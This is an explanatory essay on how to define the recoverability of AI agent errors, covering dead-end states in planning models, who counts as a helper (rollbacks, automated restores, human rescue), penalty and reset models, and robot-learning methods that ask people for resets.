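# Should an AI agent's error count as recoverable if only a rollback, an undo or a human can fix it?

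## What recoverable means, and who might do the recovering

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as editing files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages, and carries them out through tools. The people who run agents call some of the agents' mistakes recoverable and others not. Operators use this label when deciding which actions an agent may take without asking, and researchers use it when scoring agents against one another.

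Suppose an agent deletes a table from a database, and its account has no permission to restore anything. A human operator has a saved copy from a minute before the deletion and can restore the table in ten minutes. The error is recoverable if the operator's actions count, but not if only the agent's do, so two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the error is recoverable.

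### Dead ends

Planning theory has an exact version of the "no". Its standard model is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, such as which tables exist, what the code contains, and who holds which permissions. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. Each action leads to possible next states with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* builds the model around a numerical reward. Planners often work with a *goal* instead, which is a set of states that count as success.

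Every policy has some probability of ever reaching the goal from a state s. Take the highest such probability over all policies and call it P*(s). Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state with P*(s) = 0. At the goal P* is 1, and everywhere else it satisfies

P*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. So the value of a state is the value of the best action in it, and the value of an action is the average over where it might lead. There is one catch. If the agent can only wait, and waiting changes nothing, the equation reduces to P*(s) = P*(s), which any number satisfies. The right answer for such a state is 0, and Kolobov and colleagues need a separate step in their algorithm to eliminate traps of this sort.

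Calling a state a dead end is a stronger claim than saying the agent failed there. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes a dead end for a single policy, a state from which that policy never finishes, from a dead end for every policy. An agent that has a working restore command but never calls it is stuck only in the single-policy sense, because a better agent would use the command to get out.

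The definition leaves open whose actions go into the model. Help can enter in two places. The obvious one is the list of actions. If that list includes "restore the snapshot", a dropped table is no longer a dead end. The less obvious one, which causes more trouble, is the transition probabilities. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes a can-collecting robot that sometimes runs its battery flat, after which somebody rescues and recharges it. Rescue is not one of the robot's actions. It is part of the environment, modeled as a chance that searching on a low battery leads to a full battery and a reward of −3. The model therefore has no state for a flat battery. Without the rescuer, it would need a third state, with no exit.

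The chapter's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent, so the database operator is part of the environment. This still allows for the operator's help, but as part of the environment's transitions instead of the agent's list of actions: the agent "waits" and the table reappears. Judging the agent alone therefore requires excluding the operator's responses too.

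The verdict depends on the modeller's choices, which is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a video-game player that shrinks the screen image before using it. The shrinking can be modelled as part of the agent or part of the game, and the optimal values generally differ between the two models even though the program behaves identically. In a smaller example, two situations give rewards of 1 and 0. If the learner cannot tell them apart, an equally good description combines them into one situation with an average reward of 0.5. The comparison with dropped tables is limited, because whether an agent's account can call a restore is a fact about access that doesn't depend on where the modeller draws the boundary. But whether to count the operator is a choice of the kind Jiang describes.

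### Four helper sets

A helper set is the stated list of who and what may act to repair an error. Four of them cover most of what happens in practice, each containing the one before:

1. The agent's ordinary actions, such as editing code or running a query.
2. Those, plus agent-callable undo: a revert, restore or rollback that the agent has the access and permission to start itself.
3. Those, plus restores that surrounding software starts, without the agent's asking.
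4. Those, plus rescue by people after the error has happened.

Because each set of helpers contains the previous one, P*(s) can only stay the same or rise from one set to the next. Any plan that works with fewer helpers still works with more, since it can ignore the extra ones. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), which studies agents that return to earlier checkpoints, proves a similar result. It shows that a recovery mechanism limited to certain restore points can do no better, at its best, than one that can choose from all of them. A larger helper set can therefore remove dead ends but never create one. This holds for the best use of the helpers, which is what P* measures. In practice, helpers make mistakes, and an automatic rollback at the wrong moment can destroy good work.

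Which set a repair belongs to depends on circumstances, as the command `git revert` shows. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, stores a project's history as commits, or recorded changes. `git revert` adds new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones, provided the working files have no uncommitted changes. A coding agent with a shell and its own branch can run this command as easily as it can edit a file, so for that agent the repair belongs in set 1.

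Now suppose the agent has only editing tools and an account on GitHub, a site that hosts Git projects. The repair is then made with the Revert button, which opens a new pull request (a proposed change) that undoes a merged one. According to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, this requires write permission in the repository. If the agent's account has that permission and may merge the new pull request, the agent has an agent-callable undo, and the repair is in set 2. Without the permission, someone has to ask the repository's administrator, and the repair is in set 4.

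The repair also falls in set 4 if the error is on a branch with required reviews. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that changes then reach the branch only through a pull request that enough reviewers with write permission have approved. The agent can prepare the revert in seconds, but unless its account has a role that bypasses the rule, the branch stays broken until a person approves the revert. This resembles ordinary approval before an action, except that the action being approved is the repair itself.

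The distinction between sets 1 and 2 is blurry. An agent with a shell could often write the reversing edit itself, and either way it repairs its own error. The distinction is still useful because an undo usually works only if somebody saved the old state and gave the agent a way to restore it.

Databases can add a time limit to recovery. Snowflake, a cloud database company, keeps a dropped table for a retention period, one day by default and up to 90 days on its Enterprise edition, during which the command `UNDROP TABLE` restores it. According to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*, restoring a table requires ownership of it, as dropping it does, plus the right to create tables in that place. An agent that owns a table but lacks that second right can therefore drop the table but not restore it.

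When the retention period ends, a permanent table's data moves to a seven-day store that only Snowflake can read. Snowflake's *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* says that the customer must open a support case and wait several hours to several days for a best-effort recovery attempt. With the default settings, an agent with the right privileges can restore a dropped table for one day. For the next seven days, only people can recover it, and after that it is lost unless someone kept a separate copy. The same error can therefore get a different verdict thirty hours after the drop than it would at twenty.

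### One migration, five errors

For example, a company's coding agent might have to move customer records from an old database layout to a new one. The agent reaches its goal if the new layout is live and holds every record that existed on the morning of the move, and if nobody outside the company has seen customer data. Five things might go wrong.

An agent might commit a faulty migration script on its own branch. It might drop the customer table when a snapshot exists that it has permission to restore, when only an operator can restore the snapshot, or when no copy exists anywhere. (A transient Snowflake table with its retention period set to zero comes close to this last case, since a background process deletes the data after the drop.) Or, while reporting progress, it might email a confidential file of customer records to the wrong person, outside the company, who reads it.

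| Error state | Set 1: ordinary actions | Set 2: plus agent-callable undo | Set 3: plus restores by software | Set 4: plus rescue by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad commit | Way out | Way out | Way out | Way out |
| Dropped table, agent can restore the snapshot | Dead end | Way out | Way out | Way out |
| Dropped table, only an operator can restore it | Dead end | Dead end | Dead end | Way out |
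| Dropped table, no copy | Dead end | Dead end | Dead end | Dead end |
| Confidential email to the wrong person | Dead end | Dead end | Dead end | Dead end |

The choice of which outside help to count affects only the middle cases in this table, the two database tables with snapshots. The other cases stay the same under any definition, because the agent can fix the bad commit itself and no helper can restore a database table that has no copy. The agent makes the same mistake in both snapshot cases, which differ only in a permission that somebody set before the agent started.

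None of the five changes at set 3, but a small variation would. In that variation, the software around the agent checks the row counts after every step and restores the last good snapshot if records are missing, with no command for the agent to call. Zhang and Liu (2026) design control software of this general kind in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. In their running example, an agent saves an approved version of a document, then a later version that fails a check, and then a tool call breaks. The software has to resume from the approved version rather than the newer one.

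A state has a "way out" if there is any chance of reaching the goal from it. Suppose the operator, who alone can restore the table, succeeds with probability 0.8, with no second try, and the agent then finishes the migration with probability 0.95 (the numbers are invented). Under set 4, P*(s) is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Under the three smaller sets, the agent may still message the operator, but the message has no effect in the model, so P*(s) is 0. Under set 4, the state would not be a dead end even if the restore worked only one time in a thousand or took a month. Kolobov and colleagues prove a theorem in which adding one action that leads straight to the goal, for a fixed penalty, leaves no dead ends.

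Whether the email error is recoverable depends more on the goal than on who can help. If the goal is for the recipient not to have read the email, nobody can achieve it. But if the recipient only has to confirm deleting the file, compensation could work, meaning a new action that offsets the old one without restoring the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, has a separate class for "compensable" actions, which have no exact inverse but do have a follow-up that leaves the world acceptable under the new specification. Recovery might then be possible, but it would require the cooperation of the stranger who received the email.

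### Three possible answers

One could exclude outside help altogether and stop at set 2. The best reason is that the measure then describes the agent, whereas a measure that included rescues would also rise whenever the operators got quicker, even if the agent had not improved. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) define self-recovery as an agent's resolving an error through its own later reasoning and actions, "without additional external assistance". An effective rollback counts if the agent performs it. They want to know when a supervisor should step in and when to wait, which requires knowing what the agent does if left alone.

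One could include everything out to set 4. The owner of the customer table wants the records back and cares little about who restores them. If the question is how much damage an agent can do, a table that an operator can restore in ten minutes should be counted separately from one that is gone for good. Zhang and Liu partly take this approach by making recoverability a property of the whole system, which either picks a restore point and a permitted next step, or halts or calls for review. Their notion differs from P*(s) > 0, however, because a system that correctly halts when a table has no copy meets their standard even though the table is lost.

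One could also specify who can do the recovering, as in "recoverable by the agent" or "recoverable by the operator." The argument for this is that the dropped table is unrecoverable for the agent but recoverable for the operator, who has a snapshot, and "recoverable" alone omits that difference. *Revisable by Design* calls an action reversible if some inverse exists that cancels it, but doesn't specify who must run the inverse, so the definition leaves open whether the operator's snapshot counts.

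Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, close that gap by judging each action relative to a "principal", the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are under assessment. They say the earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the principal can write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They put errors that need a human to repair in a separate class, one step short of irreversible. They classify intentionally delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message.

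Even with that much spelled out, people can read the terms differently. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample of their ratings with AI assistance, 75 of 148 matched the draft labels, and the assumptions behind the mismatches included who can perform the recovery. One reviewer working from AI suggestions is weak evidence of how often people disagree, but it shows that the question comes up in actual labelling. Naming the helpers also limits which agents can be compared. An agent with a 90% recovery rate under set 4 and one with 60% under set 2 cannot go in the same ranking, and ranking agents is a large part of why people compute such rates.

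## A planning model in which the agent can pay to stop or start again

Planners usually care what it costs to reach a goal as well as whether the agent gets there. Their standard model for this is the *stochastic shortest path problem*, a Markov decision process with a goal and a cost for every action, in minutes, fuel or money. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Write C(s,a) for the cost of action a in state s, and J(s) for the lowest expected cost of getting from s to the goal. J is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

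J(s) = min over a of [C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) · J(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation. The cost of a state is the cost of the best action there plus the average remaining cost afterwards. A computer can solve it by *value iteration*. It starts with a guess for every J(s), puts the guesses into the right-hand side to get new numbers, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

Kolobov and colleagues list two conditions this model must meet. Some policy must reach the goal with probability 1 from every state, and if a policy doesn't do so from some state, its expected cost from that state must be infinite. A single dead end breaks the first condition. If the agent can only wait there, at a cost of 1 per step, value iteration raises the state's cost by 1 on every pass and never finishes.

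Any chance of a dead end makes the expected cost of reaching the goal infinite. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) gives a small example in which one action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. The second action is better, and P*, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, is 3/4 at the start. But the expected cost is infinite for both actions, so it gives no reason to prefer either. P* doesn't account for the number of steps. In the paper's other example, one action reaches the goal in a single step and another goes through a long chain of intermediate states, but both are certain to reach it, so the probability is 1 either way.

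Dead ends cause little trouble if the agent can avoid all of them from its known starting state. Kolobov and colleagues show that a suitable search from that state still works, because the costs of dead ends keep growing until the search excludes routes that lead to them. Their two main models are for problems in which no policy is certain to avoid a dead end, and they differ in whether the penalty for failure is finite or infinite.

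### A finite price for giving up

The obvious repair is to charge the agent a penalty D when it enters a dead end, and stop there. Kolobov and colleagues point out an odd consequence. Take a state with only one action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

So a state with some chance of success has a higher cost than a state with none. Raising D doesn't help, because the gap is ε for any D.

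They therefore let the agent pay D and give up in any state, dead end or not, where carrying on would cost at least D. Their illustration is someone who remembers on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper but might arrive too late. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the regular flight is the sensible choice. The equation becomes

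J(s) = min{D, min over a of [C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) · J(s′)]}

No state can now cost more than D. In the dead end where the agent could only wait, value iteration raises the cost to D and stops.

They prove that this capped model is equivalent to an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. The proof takes a problem with any number of dead ends and adds to every state an action, a′, that leads to the goal with probability 1 and costs D. Taking a′ immediately is then a policy that reaches the goal with certainty from every state, which restores the condition that dead ends violated. The remaining cost at the goal is 0, so taking a′ costs exactly D in total. Including a′ among the actions therefore puts D inside the minimum, which turns the ordinary Bellman equation into the capped one. The two versions have the same optimal policies, and in the enlarged model P*(s) = 1 for every state s.

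Oddly, someone who gives up on a concert ends up in the goal state. The mathematics allows this because only the costs matter for choosing a policy, and the "goal" in the enlarged model is just where costs stop. The same mathematics also describes an agent that calls a person, who finishes the job for a fee of D. In the database migration, D could be what an engineer charges to move the remaining customer records by hand, or what the company loses if the agent abandons the move. If the two amounts are equal, all the values of J and all the optimal policies are the same, even though the company gets its new database only if the engineer finishes the move. "This model has no dead ends" could therefore mean that somebody always finishes the job, or only that the agent can always quit.

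### The three-state example

Kolobov and colleagues use a problem with a start, a goal and a dead end. From the start, a risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with probability 1/2 each. A safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of D at the dead end, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + D/2.

At D = 4, the value in the paper, both actions cost 3. A solver that minimizes cost could therefore return either policy, although the safe action reaches the goal every time and the risky one only half the time. The safe action is the single best choice only when D is above 4. At D = 3, the risky action costs 2.5 and the safe one still costs 3. Below D = 2, the agent shouldn't try for the goal at all, because paying D at the start costs less than the risky action's 1 + D/2.

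Whether the choice at D = 3 is good depends on what the 3 represents. If it is an engineer's fee, the agent finishes half the jobs alone for 1 each, the other half cost 4 each, and every job gets done for an average of 2.5. If it is the loss from an abandoned job, the average is still 2.5, but half the jobs never get done.

It also matters where the agent may pay. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, argue that a finite penalty can create a "failure-seeking bias". In their example a safe route always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. A risky route reaches it with probability 0.4, at a cost of 25, and otherwise hits a dead end after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10 for the dead end, the risky route's expected cost is

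0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

The risky route is the better choice, even though it fails more often and has a higher cost when it succeeds, because its failures come early and have a low cost.

But Roche and colleagues charge the penalty only at dead ends. Under the rule that Kolobov and colleagues adopted, the agent could pay 10 at the start, which is less than both 19 and 20, so it would never set out on the risky route. Suppose the 10 is a person's fee for finishing the job. If the agent may hand the job over at any time, it does so immediately, but if it gets help only after it has broken something, it has a reason to take the risky route. So an operator who will rescue an agent but won't take over a job on request might end up doing more rescues if the agent minimizes cost.

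### More actions can only raise P*

The theorem about a′ is an extreme case of the rule that enlarging the helper set can't lower P*(s). To prove the rule for help that the agent can call, let B be a list of actions that contains every action in A, and suppose the actions in A still lead where they did before.

1. Every policy that uses only A is also available under B, and it reaches the goal from s with the same probability.
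2. P* is a maximum over the available policies, and adding policies can't lower a maximum, so P*(s) under B is at least P*(s) under A.

The proof is about the best that any policy could do, though, and an agent that minimizes cost may follow a different policy. In the three-state example without a′, P* at the start is 1 because of the safe action, and an agent that minimizes cost has to take that action because the risky one has infinite expected cost. Adding a′ at a cost of 3 gives the agent a way out of the dead end, so the risky policy now has the lowest expected cost, even though it leads there more often. P* is still 1, but the share of jobs that the agent finishes without using a′ drops from all to half.

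### Starting again instead of stopping

A restore seldom finishes the job. More often it puts things back to an earlier point, and the agent still has the work to do. To model that, replace a′ with a reset, which takes the agent from the dead end back to the start at a cost of c. Kolobov and colleagues don't treat this case, but the algebra is short. Let V be the expected cost of taking the risky action every time and resetting after every failure. Each attempt costs 1, and half of the attempts lead to a reset and then the same problem again:

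V = 1 + ½ · 0 + ½ · (c + V), so V = 2 + c

The safe action still costs 3, so the risky route is better when c is below 1 and the safe route is better when c is above 1. This agrees with the earlier threshold, because at c = 1 a dead end costs c + V = 4 in total, and the two actions tied at D = 4.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) assumes an action of this sort, available in every state at a fixed cost. This action is easy to confuse with a′. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2019) adapts the capped equation for an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities by trial. Its main text describes the added action as a reset to the start at a fixed cost, while its appendix describes it as a jump to the goal at the same cost. The two descriptions lead to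 opposite choices in the three-state example. If the agent can jump to the goal at a cost of 3, the risky route costs 2.5 and is the better choice, but if it can only reset at that cost, the risky route costs 5 and the safe one is better.

(A feature of the algorithm in that appendix is that the agent doesn't have to recognize a dead end. It gives each attempt a deadline and takes the added action if it hasn't reached the goal by then. An agent in an unfamiliar system usually can't tell whether it is stuck or just slow, so a rule like this is more realistic than a model in which the agent knows.)

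Now let one attempt succeed with any probability p above 0 and otherwise end in a dead end, and make resets free and unlimited. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks toward 0 as n grows, so P* at the start is 1. The average number of attempts is 1/p. The last of them needs no reset, so the expected number of resets is

1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p

P* is 1 both for an agent that succeeds half the time and for one that succeeds 1% of the time, but the first needs one reset per job on average and the second needs 99.

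This calculation requires each attempt to start afresh. It may not hold if a reset restores only part of the state, or if a failed attempt stays in the agent's context. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench, *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a success rate of 76.1% for a clean attempt and 11.3% for a retry with a failed attempt still in context.

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) uses free resets to remove failures from a calculation on purpose. It deals with averages over successful runs only, and one of its techniques is to add a free transition from the failure state back to the start. The probability of the runs that would have failed then moves to the runs that succeed. A success rate measured with unlimited free retries leaves out failures in the same way. However, the failed attempts still count toward the expected cost. In the three-state example,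 a successful risky attempt costs 1, but the expected cost with free resets is 2.

That assumes the modeler has set the right penalty for a reset. Suppose each reset takes operator time worth 5, but the modeler has entered 0. The risky route then has a total penalty of 2 in the model, so the agent chooses it over the safe route, which has a penalty of 3. The agent has optimized correctly for its model, but the risky route's true penalty is 7 because the operators spend time that the model left out.

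### An action, an event or an experimenter's reset

So far the agent has been able to choose when to call the operator, pay for the help and plan around the response. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) models human repairs this way. It covers mistakes that a robot can't correct but an operator can, at a cost, for example by clearing the workspace or replacing a worn part. The paper adds a RESET action to the model, which always leads to the initial state and earns no reward.

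The same work calls a model recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. This is a looser requirement than being able to undo changes. Nobody can unmix cream from coffee, but the change does no harm if the coffee is as good as before or better. When RESET is available, any model meets this definition if the agent can get from the initial state to every other state, so, as with a′, adding one action decides the answer for every state.

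Help can also be an event, which happens to the agent with some probability whether or not it asks. The rescuer of the can-collecting robot was help of this sort. In the three-state example, suppose that after each failure an operator notices and resets the system with probability q, and that otherwise nobody ever does. The probability P that the risky route eventually reaches the goal satisfies

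P = ½ + ½ · q · P, so P = 1/(2 − q)

With q = 0.8 this is about 0.83. It was 0.5 with no help and 1 with a reset the agent could call at any time. The agent's list of actions is the same for every value of q, so you can't tell from the list alone how much help there is.

The monotonicity proof doesn't cover events, because an event changes where the old actions lead, sometimes for the worse. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* uses a harmful event as a computational technique, ending the process with probability 1 − γ at every step. A 50-step route that would otherwise never fail then succeeds with probability γ⁵⁰, or about 61% at γ = 0.99. The paper sets γ close to 1 to keep this distortion small, and any error overstates the chance of failure. A supervisor program that sometimes stops healthy jobs has the same effect, so adding one to the helper set could lower P*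 unless the agent can switch it off or ignore it.

An experimenter's reset is different again, because it happens outside the model. When the agent gets stuck, the trial ends and somebody rebuilds the environment for the next one. This doesn't remove the dead end or change P*, but it makes the agent's record look very different from that of an agent running without interruption. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) explains that if every step carries at least some fixed risk ε of entering a state with no way back, the probability of having avoided all such states falls toward 0 as the steps go on. Regular resets limit the risk to what can build up in one interval. With a constant risk of 1% per step, the same agent would get stuck in about 18% of 20-step trials, but would have only about a 0.004% chance of not getting stuck over 1,000 steps without a reset.

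Whether a reset counts as the experimenter's step or the agent's action depends partly on how it is described in the software. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* takes the name RESET from OpenAI Gym, a widely used library of training environments. After a Gym environment signals that a trial has reached a terminal state, the agent's program is expected to call a function named "reset". Researchers might treat that call either as part of running the experiment or as one of the agent's actions.

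The choice matters if the help stops after training. An agent that trains on the three-state example with a reset cost of c = 0.5 learns to take the risky route, since 2.5 is less than 3. If it then works where no one provides resets, it gets stuck in half its jobs. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* avoids this by limiting most of its analysis to problems in which resets don't improve the best long-run average reward from the initial state. The best policy in those problems needs no resets, and the paper scores learning algorithms separately on reward and number of resets. The three-state example fails the corresponding test when c is below 1, because resets then lower the best cost from 3 to 2 + c.

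### An infinite price for failure

Kolobov and colleagues' other main model is for failures to which nobody would assign a finite cost. Their example is an expedition to the top of Mount Everest, where a dead end may mean someone's death. D is infinite in this model, so every policy that might fail has an infinite expected cost. They therefore rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal, and break ties in favor of the lower expected cost over the runs that succeed. In the three-state example without help, the safe action reaches the goal with probability 1 and the other action with probability 0.5, so the safe action is better regardless of its cost.

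Leaving out the cost of failed runs is debatable. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time, and their successful runs cost the same, but one fails after an hour and the other after 40 hours. The two-stage rule treats them as equal. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) uses a criterion that still maximizes the probability of success but also counts the cost of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that this criterion stops counting cost when the goal becomes unreachable, using an action that gives up and ends the run. A run that ends this way is still a failure, so this action, unlike a′, can't make a dead end disappear.

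By a theorem, every problem has a smallest threshold such that, for every finite penalty D above it, the capped model has exactly the same optimal policies as the infinite-penalty model. This is because, once D is large enough, a policy with less than the best possible chance of success incurs more in extra penalties than it could save elsewhere. The threshold in the three-state example is 4. At or below the threshold there is no such guarantee, and Kolobov and colleagues note that an optimal policy's chance of reaching the goal can be arbitrarily low.

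They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, though they say it is usually easy to guess a large enough D by inspecting the problem. On 21 problems from two planning-competition domains, D = 500 gave policies that were optimal under both criteria. The capped model was also at least ten times faster to solve. Raising D to 500 million changed the running time by no more than a factor of 1.5, so guessing far too high did not slow solving much, at least on these problems.

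It is easier to guess too low a value for the penalty, D, than those tests suggest. Suppose one plan costs 10 and succeeds 99.0% of the time, and another costs 1,000 and succeeds 99.1% of the time, with each plan costing the same whether it succeeds or fails. The second plan costs 990 more and avoids the penalty in one extra case per thousand, so it is better only when D is above 990,000. The infinite-penalty model chooses the second plan regardless of the extra cost. Many operators would think that absurd, and *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* argues that rules that put success first may be too conservative. It instead lets the user set an acceptable probability of failure, while Roche and colleagues let the operator set a minimum probability of success. In both, the planner then minimizes cost within that limit.

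Ranking success above cost doesn't stop an agent from choosing a risky route when resets cost little. If the reset is put back on the list of actions in the three-state example, the risky and safe routes both reach the goal with probability 1. The agent then chooses by cost, which is 2 + c for the risky route and 3 for the safe one. With a reset cost of 0.5, it takes the route that fails half the time. An infinite penalty for dead ends also has no effect if the model includes help that always gets the agent out of them.

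## Robots that need a person to reset them

The planners in the previous section had a model of where every action could lead. A robot that learns by trial and error has to discover this by acting, and some actions leave it stuck. For example, a robot arm that pushes a block off the table can't reach down to get it, so practice stops until a person puts the block back.

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. Ordinary training splits this into short trials, with a reset after each one. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts the typical interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes. Resets are easy in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody often has to do them by hand. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) argued that waiting for these resets was the main bottleneck for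 many real tasks, since a robot collects no data until the person arrives.

"Leave No Trace" describes training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return to a starting state. Before carrying out an action the forward policy has chosen, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the reset policy's reward is 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy early. If the reset policy then fails N times in a row, the program requests a "hard" reset by a person.

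In simulation, this method eventually matched ordinary training on a puck-pushing task with half as many hard resets. On a task where a simulated cheetah could run off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. Raising N from 1 to 4 on the pushing task cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 and reduced the reward by less than 25%.

N failures in a row show only that the current reset policy can't return the robot to its starting state, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Early in training, when that policy is still poor, a person may be rescuing a robot that a better policy would have freed.

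### Why the person is left out of the definition

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a robot's request for help depends on the state it is in. Two states belong to the same connected component if the robot has some chance of getting from each to the other. A state is *reversible* if it is in the same component as the starting states, and irreversible otherwise. Since the robot reached its present state from a starting state, that state is reversible if the robot has some chance of getting back.

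An irreversible state differs from a dead end, which is a state from which the robot can't reach the goal. An arm that cuts a cable tie can't uncut it, so the new state is irreversible even if cutting the tie was the goal. But Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy stays among reversible states, because otherwise somebody would have to reset the scene after every success. If all the goal states are in the starting component, the irreversible states are the same as the dead ends. If a robot could reach the goal from an irreversible state, it could then return to the start, which would make the state reversible. Every irreversible state therefore has P*(s) = 0 when only the robot's own actions count.

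Xie and colleagues model the person as a reset action, like the one in the planning models. The learning program can choose the reset or any of the robot's ordinary actions, but reversibility depends only on the ordinary actions.

They don't argue for keeping the reset action out of the definition, but the reason follows from how they use the definition. If a reset counted, every state would be reversible, as in the planning models, even the one with the block on the floor. Their method teaches the robot to avoid irreversible states by penalizing them, so it would have nothing to penalize. The robot also asks for help only when it judges that its state is irreversible, so it would never call the person who does the reset.

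### Learning to avoid getting stuck, and when to ask

The method, called PAINT, starts by changing the reward. An action that leads to a reversible state earns its usual reward r. An action that leads to an irreversible state earns

R_min − ε

where R_min is the lowest reward the task can give and ε sets the size of the extra penalty. Without a reset the robot would stay stuck, so it would get this amount at every later step too. Future rewards count for less by a factor of γ per step, which makes the total value of getting stuck

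(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, for instance, this is −10. The program can use that number directly instead of learning it from a long series of bad steps. Xie and colleagues set ε to 0 in two of their four tasks, which still gives getting stuck the lowest value any course of action could have.

Somebody has to tell the robot which states were irreversible. Labeling every state would be tedious, but the robot can't leave an irreversible state by itself, so each run consists of a reversible stretch followed, perhaps, by an irreversible one. The program only needs to find the boundary. It asks the person about the state halfway through the run. If that state was reversible, the boundary must be later, and if not, it must be at that point or earlier. The program repeats this with the half that remains. A run of length T takes O(log T) questions, so a run of 25,000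 steps needs about 15. (This relies on nobody helping unasked. A passer-by who quietly put the block back would break the search.)

A neural network learns from these labels to estimate how likely any state is to be reversible. When its estimate falls below 0.5, the robot requests a reset. Before the person steps in, the robot can take a few hundred random actions to collect more examples of being stuck, which made learning noticeably more efficient in one of the tests. The person then answers the questions and resets the scene in one visit.

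Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much the network's mistakes can cost. If its estimate is never wrong by more than δ in any state, the value of the learned policy is within

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible, where R_max is the highest reward. This is weaker than it looks. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0 and γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 gives a bound of 200, but no policy can be worth more than 100. The evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

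### What the experiments found

There were four tasks, all in simulation. The resets in this table are the approximate totals that PAINT used.

| Task | How the robot gets stuck | Scheduled resets | Resets used | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Enters a trench | Every 500 steps | On schedule | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug | Drops it outside a boundary | Every 200,000 steps | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Drops it off the table | Every 100,000 steps | 124 | 2,083 |
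| Running at a set speed | Flips onto its back | None | 750 | 8,748 |

The maze experiment compared PAINT with two safe-learning methods that need a label at every step, 200,000 in all. The mug and peg experiments compared it with Leave No Trace and two other methods. PAINT needed around 100 interventions over 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods, and it needed them less often as training went on. In the running task, it used about as many resets as a version that was given the true label of every state.

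In the maze, the network correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the robot could easily have left. This helped by reducing the area to explore, because the robot had no need to go anywhere off that path. For a different goal in the same maze, these labels could be badly wrong.

The reset count also leaves out some of the human effort. For each reset, a person answered an average of about 13 questions to label states in the mug task and 17 in the peg task. The mug robot also started with 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states. The number of labels, at least, could probably be much lower. The maze task needed fewer than 100 when the program asked only about states where the network was unsure.

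### Performance per intervention

Researchers usually compare learning methods by how quickly performance improves with the number of steps. Xie and colleagues instead plot it against the number of interventions. Their measure, *intervention-efficiency*, adds up how far the policy falls short of the best one after each intervention:

I = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_k)]

Here π_k is the policy after k interventions, π* is the best policy, and J is a policy's score from a starting state. A lower total is better. Suppose the best score is 1. A robot that scores 0, 0.5 and 0.9 after zero, one and two interventions, and 1 from then on, has a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. A robot that starts at 0 and improves by 0.2 per intervention has a total of 3. The first robot ranks higher even if it takes ten times as many steps between interventions, which is reasonable if robot time costs much less than people's time.

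A low intervention count doesn't by itself show that a method works. One of the compared methods couldn't request a reset, so it used only ten interventions, but it made no meaningful progress. Xie and colleagues also tested a version of PAINT that asked for help when the expected reward was low. It made about half as many requests in the mug task but ended up performing clearly worse.

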